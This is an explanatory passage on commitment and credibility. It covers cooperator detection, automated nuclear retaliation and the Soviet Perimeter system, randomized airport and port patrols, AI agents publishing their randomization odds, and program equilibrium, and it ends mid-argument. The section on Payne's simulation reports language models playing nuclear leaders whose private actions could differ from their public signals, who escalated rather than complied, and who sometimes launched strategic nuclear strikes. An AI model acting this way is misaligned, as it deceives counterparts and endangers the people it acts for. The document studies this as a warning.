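It is also hard to explain how such signals began. The first person with a faint tendency to blush would have gained nothing from it, because nobody yet knew what it meant. Frank proposes that these expressions originally had some other cause and became useful as signals only after people learned to read them. This is plausible for physical signs of agitation, but it does not explain why people who would benefit from concealment did not evolve better control of these expressions.

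People also differ in whether they benefit from being readable. If half the responders in the coin game are resentful and proposers can't tell which, every responder gets an offer of 4. If proposers learn to tell them apart, the resentful responders still get 4 but the others get only 1. Ordinary responders therefore gain by hiding their temperament or imitating resentment. Gauthier's cooperators need to be able to read others as well as be readable because, as *Morals by Convention* notes, a transparent cooperator in a mixed population risks being exploited.

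### How well people spot cooperators

Frank tested the idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Students who had just met talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, in private, and predicted what each would do. The stakes were $3, $2, $1 and $0, the same proportions as Gauthier's payoffs. The students could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce a promise. The 198 predictions turned out as follows:

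| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted to cooperate** | 130 | 31 |
| **Predicted to defect** | 16 | 21 |

Of the partners whom students expected to defect, 57% did so, compared with 26% of all partners. Guessing would produce a result this good less than one time in a thousand. Half an hour of conversation therefore helped students predict what a stranger would do, though some of the information may have come from promises rather than involuntary signs of emotion.

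Overall, the students were right 76% of the time, only slightly better than the 74% they would have scored by predicting cooperation every time. Most of their errors were the kind that helps cheats. They recognised 89% of the partners who cooperated, but they also expected cooperation from 60% of those who defected.

These rates do not meet Gauthier's condition. The ratio of 89% to 60% is about 1.5, and with 74% of the population cooperating, it would have to exceed about 2.4. A constrained maximiser who read people this well would average $1.50 a game, while a straightforward maximiser who faced such people would average $1.88. The calculation is rough, because one choice in a laboratory does not reveal a lasting disposition. People who have known each other for years may be better judges. But it suggests that reading people better than chance is not enough to make a cooperative disposition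 advantageous.

Other studies found similar or weaker results. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) asked people to watch contestants play a prisoner's dilemma on a television game show and estimate how likely each was to cooperate. On average, the estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. Their judgments were right 54% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

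Timing may also matter. In a 2007 study, Jan Verplaetse and colleagues showed people photographs of players in a prisoner's dilemma. Observers could pick out defectors better than chance from pictures taken while the players were making their real decisions, but not from neutral pictures or ones taken during a practice round. The observers were probably detecting a reaction to the decision itself, which would help a partner who could still change their own move but would be little help to someone deciding in advance whom to trust.

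## Automated nuclear retaliation

The owner of the stolen briefcase goes to court out of anger, even though doing so loses money. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat with the same weakness. Suppose a state promises to answer a nuclear attack in kind. If the attack comes, the threat has already failed, and retaliating will not undo the damage. It may lead to the loss of more cities if the attacker has kept some missiles in reserve. A government that weighed only the consequences at that moment would not retaliate, and an enemy who foresees this has less to fear.

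In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter large nuclear attacks on a country's own territory. Deterrence is more doubtful when a state threatens nuclear war over something smaller, such as an ally or conquered land. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence, because such threats are so hard to believe. Others reply that a government can make such threats believable by giving up some control over what happens next.

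### A risk instead of a certainty

Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which nobody fully controls the outcome. This is stronger than a government saying it may retaliate, depending on how it sees things at the time, because that government admits it will still have a choice, and the enemy can guess what it will choose. For example, a person in a rowing boat cannot credibly threaten to capsize it and drown both passengers, but they can rock it, which puts both in real danger until the other passenger gives in.

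Schelling defined brinkmanship by comparing the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, on which two enemies roped together may slip against their will. A leader cannot stand safely at the edge and decide whether to jump. Western troops in Europe could threaten the Soviet Union with this risk even if they could not win a local war, because any fighting would raise the chance that a false alarm, a panicking commander or a misunderstanding would lead to a general war that neither side had chosen. If the Soviet Union took the risk and nothing happened, the threat would still stand, because surviving the risk once would not make it smaller the next time.

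Schelling's ideal device was a box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner sets it running and shows the enemy that it has a known probability of starting a total war each day, and that nobody can stop it until the enemy complies. The probability has to be small because the owner faces the same risk from the first day.

### Officers and public pledges

A government can also pass the decision to somebody more likely to fire. Schelling mentions proposals from the 1950s to give nuclear weapons to those with the strongest resolve. Giving launch authority to military commanders works similarly, and it still works if an attack kills the country's leaders. But a commander might fire without good reason. A commander might also refuse to fire, so the enemy can still hope for restraint.

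A leader can instead make the threat in public, like the union officials who pledged to win $2 an hour. The leader would then lose support by backing down, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. In 2000, Scott Sagan warned that even vague threats could create a "commitment trap". American governments had long hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan argued that after such an attack, a president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons just to preserve a reputation for keeping commitments.

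A survey experiment with 1,001 American adults tested whether the public would punish a president for backing down. Participants read social media posts by a fictional President Smith about an imminent North Korean chemical attack. One group read only that the attack was coming. A second group also read that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating", with all military options on the table, and a third read an explicit nuclear threat. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith ordered either a nuclear or a conventional response.

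The vague threat left President Smith free to choose a conventional response. When Smith did so, approval was no lower after the vague threat than after no threat, but it was clearly lower after the explicit one. People who had read the vague threat also disapproved more of a nuclear response than of a conventional one. Neither threat made people more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

Leaders can therefore hint at nuclear use with little political risk, but a threat they can abandon without penalty is a weak commitment. The experiment does not rule out Sagan's trap altogether, because a president may misjudge the public or worry more about allies and enemies.

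### A machine that launches by itself

Officers and presidents can both refuse to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system makes a threat more credible because a computer will launch whether or not doing so is suicidal, unless somebody programs it otherwise. Automation is about as close as a state can come to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. But people still have to build the system, switch it on and not override it, so some doubt remains about whether it would launch.

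The main drawback of this commitment is that the machine may launch by accident. Suppose an enemy wants a disputed province. It gets 0 by staying away, 1 by taking the province unopposed and −19 from a nuclear war. The defender gets 1 if the enemy stays away, 0 if it loses the province and −99 from a nuclear war. The defender's leaders would never fire, so without the machine the enemy invades.

The defender now installs a machine that launches in response to an invasion with a probability that the defender sets and the enemy knows. The machine may also launch by accident when nobody has invaded. Schelling's model assumes that the risk of an accidental launch is proportional to the probability of launching after an invasion. Suppose a machine that always responds to an invasion has a 2% chance of launching by accident during the crisis.

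| Chance of launch after an invasion | Enemy's average payoff from invading | Chance of accidental launch | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| 50% | −9 | 1% | 0 |
| 100% | −19 | 2% | −1 |

A machine that always fires deters the enemy, but it leaves the defender worse off than losing the province would. A 10% chance of launch also deters the enemy, with a tenth of the danger. Schelling's general condition for a threat worth making is

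1/(1 + *X*) < π < 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*))

where π is the chance of launch after an invasion, *X* and *Y* are what a war costs the enemy and the defender (19 and 99), and *a* is the chance of an accident with a machine that always fires (0.02). Here π must lie between 5% and 50%, and the best setting is just above 5%.

The machine is much less attractive if the leaders' own threat is already somewhat credible. If the enemy would stay away nine times in ten without the machine, the defender already averages 0.9. Any setting above 5% means an accident risk above 0.1%, which reduces the defender's average to less than 0.9, so the machine does more harm than good.

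The risk of an accident also accumulates. A 0.2% chance each month becomes about 21% over ten years, so a defender should switch the machine on only in a crisis. An unreliable machine also gives the enemy less reason to comply, because an accident would destroy the enemy even if it had complied.

These payoffs are invented, but false alarms do happen. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an officer in the same position today might trust the machine. They add that hackers could attack an automated system, and that developers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train one on.

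### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine. It was called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, and KPBS (2009) dates it to 1984. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the best-known account, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had visited its bunkers. As Thompson describes it, the system worked in four steps:

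1. Perimeter lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on during a crisis.
2. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detected one, it checked its communication links to the war room of the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down. Officials who could order a counterattack were presumably still alive.
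4. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to the duty officers in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

In this account, Perimeter delegated the final decision to junior officers, and a machine determined when the delegation took effect. An officer in the bunker could still refuse to launch, which made retaliation less certain but gave some protection against a faulty sensor.

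The evidence is thin, however. *The Dead Hand* (2009) credits the arms expert Bruce Blair with revealing the first details in 1993. Later evidence came from interviews with former Soviet officials, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected for the US Defense Department in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The interviews, declassified in 2009, showed doubts about whether Perimeter was reliable and whether the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it. They also raised the possibility that the system could launch without human approval.

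The Soviet government never told the United States about Perimeter. Yarynich later called this "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012), because a retaliatory system can deter only an adversary who knows about it.

Thompson gives three reasons for the silence: the Soviets were secretive by habit, they feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to restrain themselves. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. Leaders who waited to see whether the warning was real might lose the chance to retaliate, but Perimeter let them switch the system on and wait.

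Perimeter could have this calming effect without the Americans knowing about it, because it made waiting safer for Soviet leaders. Telling the Americans would have added deterrence without making waiting any less safe, so the calming effect does not explain why Soviet leaders kept the system secret. Fear of sabotage is a better explanation. Schelling noted the general dilemma that the evidence needed to prove a threat may also help the enemy defend against it.

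### An automated threat over Estonia

There is no historical record of a state using an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

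In one version, people control the nuclear launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will carry it out automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO strike. British and American intelligence agencies confirm Putin's order in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that the system is on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

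| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier?** | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| **Did it reduce support for crossing the red line?** | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
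| **Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier?** | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it in each version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these, possibly because people already held strong views once Russia had made any nuclear threat.

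Respondents in the first survey read an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey omitted this statement because a real system might allow a human override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

Each member of the public read one version of the scenario, while each MP read both, in random order. In theory, automation should make a target back down because it makes nuclear use seem more likely. The MPs' answers fit this theory only in part, since they backed down more when the threat was automated but did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, which made them more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may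 also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to explain a retreat to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the surveys did not test them.

The scenario also removes the hardest part of the problem, because participants are told that the system exists and is on. A real government would have to prove this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think states are very unlikely to share the source code of a launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage, states have a reason to claim falsely that they have automated. A leader could run a visible test or make a public announcement, and spies might confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a partly believed claim could influence an adversary, but they describe the effects in their surveys as modest.

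### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

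Opponents responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. Conflicts escalated faster when both players had high credibility. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

These results do not test whether a binding commitment deters an opponent. The models could announce their intentions but were not bound by them. They also moved at the same time, so neither could respond to a commitment the other had just made. Two sides determined to carry out their threats in such a game are like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, which may be why credibility on both sides made matters worse.

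Payne's simulation shows how these models behaved under particular rules, and small changes in those rules changed the results a good deal. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made compromise look like defeat.

The simulation is weaker evidence about governments and more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to take advice from a language model or delegate decisions to it. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A threat that would make a cautious human leader back down might therefore make a model escalate.

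### Official policy on human control

Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, while Russia has not. These commitments are informal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally renounced such algorithms.

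In November 2026, presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a broader understanding about military AI. They agreed that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

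On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding international ban on automated launch, although they think compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. A formal promise would at least make automating launch more politically damaging for a government that had signed it. But a government would face the same difficulty in proving that a person controls its missiles as in proving that a machine does, because the most direct evidence is in the launch system itself, which it could not safely let an enemy inspect.

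## Airport patrols that attackers can watch

A state with an automated launch system could not safely let an enemy read the system's code. Airport police have a milder version of this problem, because anyone who watches their patrols for long enough can learn the routine. Police can respond by randomizing the patrols. A watcher can then learn how likely a patrol is to be in each place, but not where it will be on a given day.

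### One patrol and two terminals

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. A successful attack on the large terminal is worth 2 to the attacker, and a successful attack on the small one is worth 1. The police lose whatever the attacker gains. An attack on a guarded terminal fails and gains nothing. The attacker knows how likely the police are to guard each terminal, but not where the patrol is on the day.

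| Chance that the patrol is at the large terminal | Attacker's average gain at the large terminal | Attacker's average gain at the small terminal | Police's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If a patrol always guards the large terminal, the attacker hits the small one, for a loss of 1. Guarding the large terminal two-thirds of the time cuts the average loss to 2/3, because the two terminals are then equally good targets. Choosing by a fair coin toss is no better than always guarding the large terminal, since it leaves the more valuable terminal open too often.

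The police lose nothing by publishing these odds. If the attacker could not observe the odds, the police would use the same ones in equilibrium and still lose 2/3 on average.

The police have to keep each day's draw secret, however. An attacker who learned it would always go to the unguarded terminal, gaining 1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time. The police would then lose 4/3 on average, more than with a fixed patrol. Randomising is better than a fixed patrol only if the attacker learns the draw less than half the time.

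### What a leader gains by mixing

When the players' interests partly coincide, a leader can do better by publishing its odds than by moving unobserved. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this in 2006 with a small game. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, use a version with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
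| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader does better with A whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to B, the follower plays D and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to an even mix of A and B, the follower averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it plays D and the leader averages 3.5. The follower prefers D as long as the leader plays A less than two-thirds of the time, so the leader can raise its average toward 3.67 by playing A more often.

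The follower must not see the draw before it moves. If it did, it would answer A with C and B with D, and a leader using the even mix would average only 2.5.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves, except in special games with exact ties. The same holds for correlated equilibria, a broader class in which players may act on private advice from a common source. In games with ties, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, as their earlier paper *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) explains, and the comparison is then between ranges.

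Committing cannot leave the leader worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, because the leader can always publish the odds it would have used there, and the follower's best reply would be the same. If the follower is indifferent between two replies, the leader can usually adjust the odds slightly so that the follower prefers the one that suits the leader. But the guarantee doesn't cover a leader who can commit only to a single action, such as police with a fixed patrol. It also assumes that the follower knows the odds exactly, without the noise in the market leader example.

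### Police who do not know if anyone is watching

Some attackers strike without watching the patrols first, perhaps because the officers are undercover. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) showed that in many cases police can still safely use patrol odds designed for an attacker who has studied them.

In a security game, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues studied games in which any patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover only some of them. They proved that the defender's best patrol probabilities against an attacker who watches are then also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. If there are several equilibria, the defender can use its strategy from any of them, because each forms an equilibrium with every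 equilibrium strategy for the attacker. The result covers the Los Angeles airport patrols and patrols of ports.

The result can fail if a patrol has to cover targets together. In one of their examples, a single patrol guards either a pair of attractive targets or a pair of minor ones. Call the attractive targets the decoy and the terminal:

| Target attacked | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Police's payoff if guarded | Police's payoff if unguarded |
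|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoy** | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| **Terminal** | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |

Police who know that the attacker is watching should guard this pair about half the time. The attacker then has no reason to prefer the terminal to the decoy, and the police get about 9.5 from an attack on the decoy. If the attacker isn't watching, the police would rather guard the pair every day. The attacker expects this and attacks the terminal, which leaves the police with −2. Here the police gain from being watched, because they can show the attacker that they sometimes leave the decoy open.

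Air marshals have this problem because they must fly tours that return to where they started. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on some flights. But Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe it.

In their simulations, the best patrol probabilities against an attacker who watches were almost always equilibrium probabilities too, even without the condition on patrols. Exceptions were much more common when an attacker could hit several targets at once. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) studies such coordinated attacks and finds that a defender who commits to a mixed strategy still does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium.

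Attackers who can see the patrol odds do not need to know what the police value, because they would only use that knowledge to infer the odds. An agent can therefore publish its odds without publishing its objective, although the odds may partly reveal what it is protecting.

### Checkpoints and dog teams in Los Angeles

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one road checkpoint a day, which stayed in place all day. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, report that the locations followed a fixed sequence that eventually repeated, so an observer could predict the next one. In August 2007 the police began scheduling checkpoints with a program called ARMOR, and in November they extended it to patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. As Pita and colleagues describe it, the program works as follows:

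1. For each road or terminal and each type of attacker, the police and researchers estimate payoffs based on the chance of catching the attacker and the damage an attack would do.
2. The program lists the possible deployments. In the largest game for the dog teams, the police had 784, while each type of attacker could choose one of seven terminals or not attack at all.
3. A solver calculates the odds that give the police the highest average payoff, assuming that each type of attacker knows the odds and responds as well as it can.
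4. The program uses these odds to draw a deployment at random for each time slot.
5. Officers review the schedule and can require or forbid particular checkpoints.

Officers may need to override the schedule when they have fresh intelligence, but frequent overrides would distort its probabilities. Suppose they can set up checkpoints on two of three roads. The program chooses roads A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. If officers forbid a checkpoint on road C, the program always chooses A and B, and an attacker who notices can safely use C. ARMOR displays a warning when an override forces an unlikely deployment or rules out a likely one. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice the officers did not change the recommended schedules.

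According to the model behind ARMOR, three dog teams following ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, for example, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. The comparison shows why it helps to give important targets more weight, but it relies on the same estimated payoffs that ARMOR used to choose its schedule.

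Laboratory experiments tested ARMOR's method more independently. Volunteers played attackers trying to take gold defended by pirates. They chose where to attack and earned money according to their success. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much of the defence the volunteers could observe, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's method outperformed defending every location with equal probability in every condition, often by a wide margin.

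### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

The US Coast Guard began using a related system, PROTECT, in Boston in April 2011. According to *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012), the program first lists the routes a boat can complete in the time allowed and what the crew could do in each area. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attacker but leave less time for other areas. The program then calculates the probability of choosing each patrol and uses those probabilities to draw a schedule. It also picks the starting times at random.

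ARMOR assumes that attackers always choose their best target, but PROTECT allows for mistakes. The probability that an attacker chooses target *i* is

qᵢ = exp(λGᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λGⱼ)

where Gᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from that target and λ measures how consistently the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ increases the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. The researchers settled on 1.5 after discussions with Coast Guard experts. At that value, an attacker choosing between expected gains of 2 and 1 picks the better target about 82% of the time.

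This assumption also made the plan less sensitive to errors by the crews. In simulations where actual coverage of each target differed from the plan by up to 20 percentage points, PROTECT's plan did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, no matter how consistently the attacker chose the best target. This is because the other plan makes several targets equally attractive, so too little coverage at any of them creates a weak point.

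Before PROTECT, the Boston patrols had a clear weekly pattern, with few on one day and many on another. Afterwards the pattern disappeared, and boats visited the more valuable areas consistently through the week. The U.S. Coast Guard also reported that predictable patterns had gone and that important sites received more patrols. By August 2012 it was testing the system in New York, according to *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* describes the system's later extension to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

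Random schedules did not always look random to the people using them. One user noticed that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether the program was faulty. But if each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start in any of 24 hours, about two hours will have no patrol starts on average.

### Counting attacks that did not happen

A security system may catch attackers or deter them from trying. Taylor and colleagues consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the system. Switching the system off on some days to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical. Laboratory experiments can test only volunteers, not terrorists, and a surprise mock attack on a real airport could hurt someone.

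Results from the field are therefore hard to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in a single stop. But nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and the police had also received a larger budget and set up more checkpoints. Both successful deterrence and searching the wrong cars could reduce the number of weapons found.

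The evidence from Boston has similar weaknesses. A Coast Guard team acting as attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illegal activity although the number of boats had not increased. However, the same team had given the crews better patrol guidance, so PROTECT may not explain all of the improvement. The evaluations show convincingly that the schedules became less predictable, but not that they prevented attacks.

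Taylor and colleagues argue that publicity does not weaken ARMOR, because its odds are calculated for an attacker who has already studied them. They list coverage on local television and in *Newsweek*, and report that experts think such visibility helps deter attackers.

### When part of the schedule leaks

An attacker may find out where some of today's patrols are, for example by passing one target on the way to another. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two patrols. Without a leak, the police can get an average payoff of 0 by guarding targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each.

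The simplest way to get those odds is to guard targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 otherwise. But an attacker who sees whether target 1 has a guard then knows the whole deployment, and the police's average falls to −4/3. Mixing more combinations of targets, without changing the odds for any single target, improves it to −8/9. The best plan always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing new by looking there, and divides the other patrol among the remaining targets. This raises the average to −1/3.

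Game wardens are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can move only so far from one hour to the next. Xu, Tambe and colleagues give an example in *The Curse of Correlation in Security Games and Principle of Max-Entropy* (2017) in which a poacher who watches one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon. They proved that when the defender uses all its patrols, seeing whether a target is guarded reveals something about the others, provided that target's protection varies. Their remedy is to choose the most unpredictable schedule that keeps the desired odds of guarding each target. In the example, this reduced their measure of leaked information from 1.31 to 0.17.

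### Publishing a software agent's odds

Suppose a company's AI agent can check only one of two suppliers' invoices each day, and overcharging would cost the company 2 at the large supplier and 1 at the small one. If only one supplier will try to overcharge on a given day and the two share what they know, this is the same as the terminal problem. Even if the suppliers read that the agent checks the large one two-thirds of the time, the company's average loss is still only 2/3.

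That protection disappears if they can also predict the draws. Programs commonly generate random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone with a copy of the agent and its seed could run the copy to see which supplier the agent will check tomorrow. The company would then lose 4/3 on average, so it can publish the code but must keep the seed private.

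The agent also has to follow the published odds. If it checked the large supplier only 60% of the time, perhaps because those invoices took longer, the suppliers could notice and raise the company's loss to 0.8. In the game with actions A and B, the leader is more tempted to cheat. If the follower trusts the even mix and plays D, the leader can get 4 instead of 3.5 by always playing A, so the follower needs some assurance that the draws are genuine.

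Observers can gain this assurance only slowly from past behaviour. Over 100 days, an agent that checks the large supplier two-thirds of the time will usually do so on between 57 and 76 days, so a small departure from the rule could go unnoticed for months. One remedy is for the owner to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed in advance and reveal the seed once the draws are over. Others can then confirm that the agent followed the draws, which they could not have predicted. They still could not tell whether the owner had tried many seeds and kept a convenient one, unless somebody else supplied part of the seed after the owner had published the fingerprint.

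## Programs that read each other's code

In the last example, the suppliers could read the company's agent, but not vice versa. If every player sends a program, each program can take the others' code as an input and choose its action accordingly. A player can then commit to cooperate if and only if the other side does, which would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave this setting its usual form. Any ordinary game can become a program game:

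1. Each player submits a program without seeing what the others have submitted.
2. A computer gives each program the code of all the others and runs it. The program outputs an action, or a set of odds for choosing one.
3. The players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Tennenholtz took the underlying idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had pointed out that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

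Some dealings between AI systems could follow this model literally. In *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Caspar Oesterheld gives Filan (2026) the example of a charity that lets an AI system manage its donations and publishes the system's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a "program" could also be a prompt that a person writes and a language model interprets.

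### Promises that refer to each other

Conditional commitments can become circular, like contracts that refer to each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's action, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome keeps both promises.

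They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Their example is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive with all others. The lawyers know each other's types, so every pairing has a definite result. Hiring a flexible lawyer is then at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

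### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program of this kind compares the two texts:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

With the earlier payoffs (5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone), two copies of the program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already found this program in the 1980s.

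This approach is fragile because the programs' texts must match exactly. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space would be enough to make both programs defect. So would writing one of them as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", although the meaning is the same. Two people writing separate programs would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

A program that checks for only part of a text in its rival's code is more tolerant but easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs looked for a particular word in their rival's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

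### Cooperating after a proof

A more robust program looks at what its rival will do instead of how somebody wrote it. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, published one that grew out of unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it:

```
if there is a proof that other_program cooperates with this_program:
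    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

No rival can exploit this program, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. The program never cooperates with a rival that defects, so a rival that defects gets 1. A rival can get at most 3, by cooperating in a way that the program can prove.

When two such programs meet, both cooperate, though this is less obvious. Program A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, which depends on whether B can prove that A will, and so on. This regress does not prevent the proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that, for any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

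Here P is the statement "A and B both cooperate", and the argument goes as follows:

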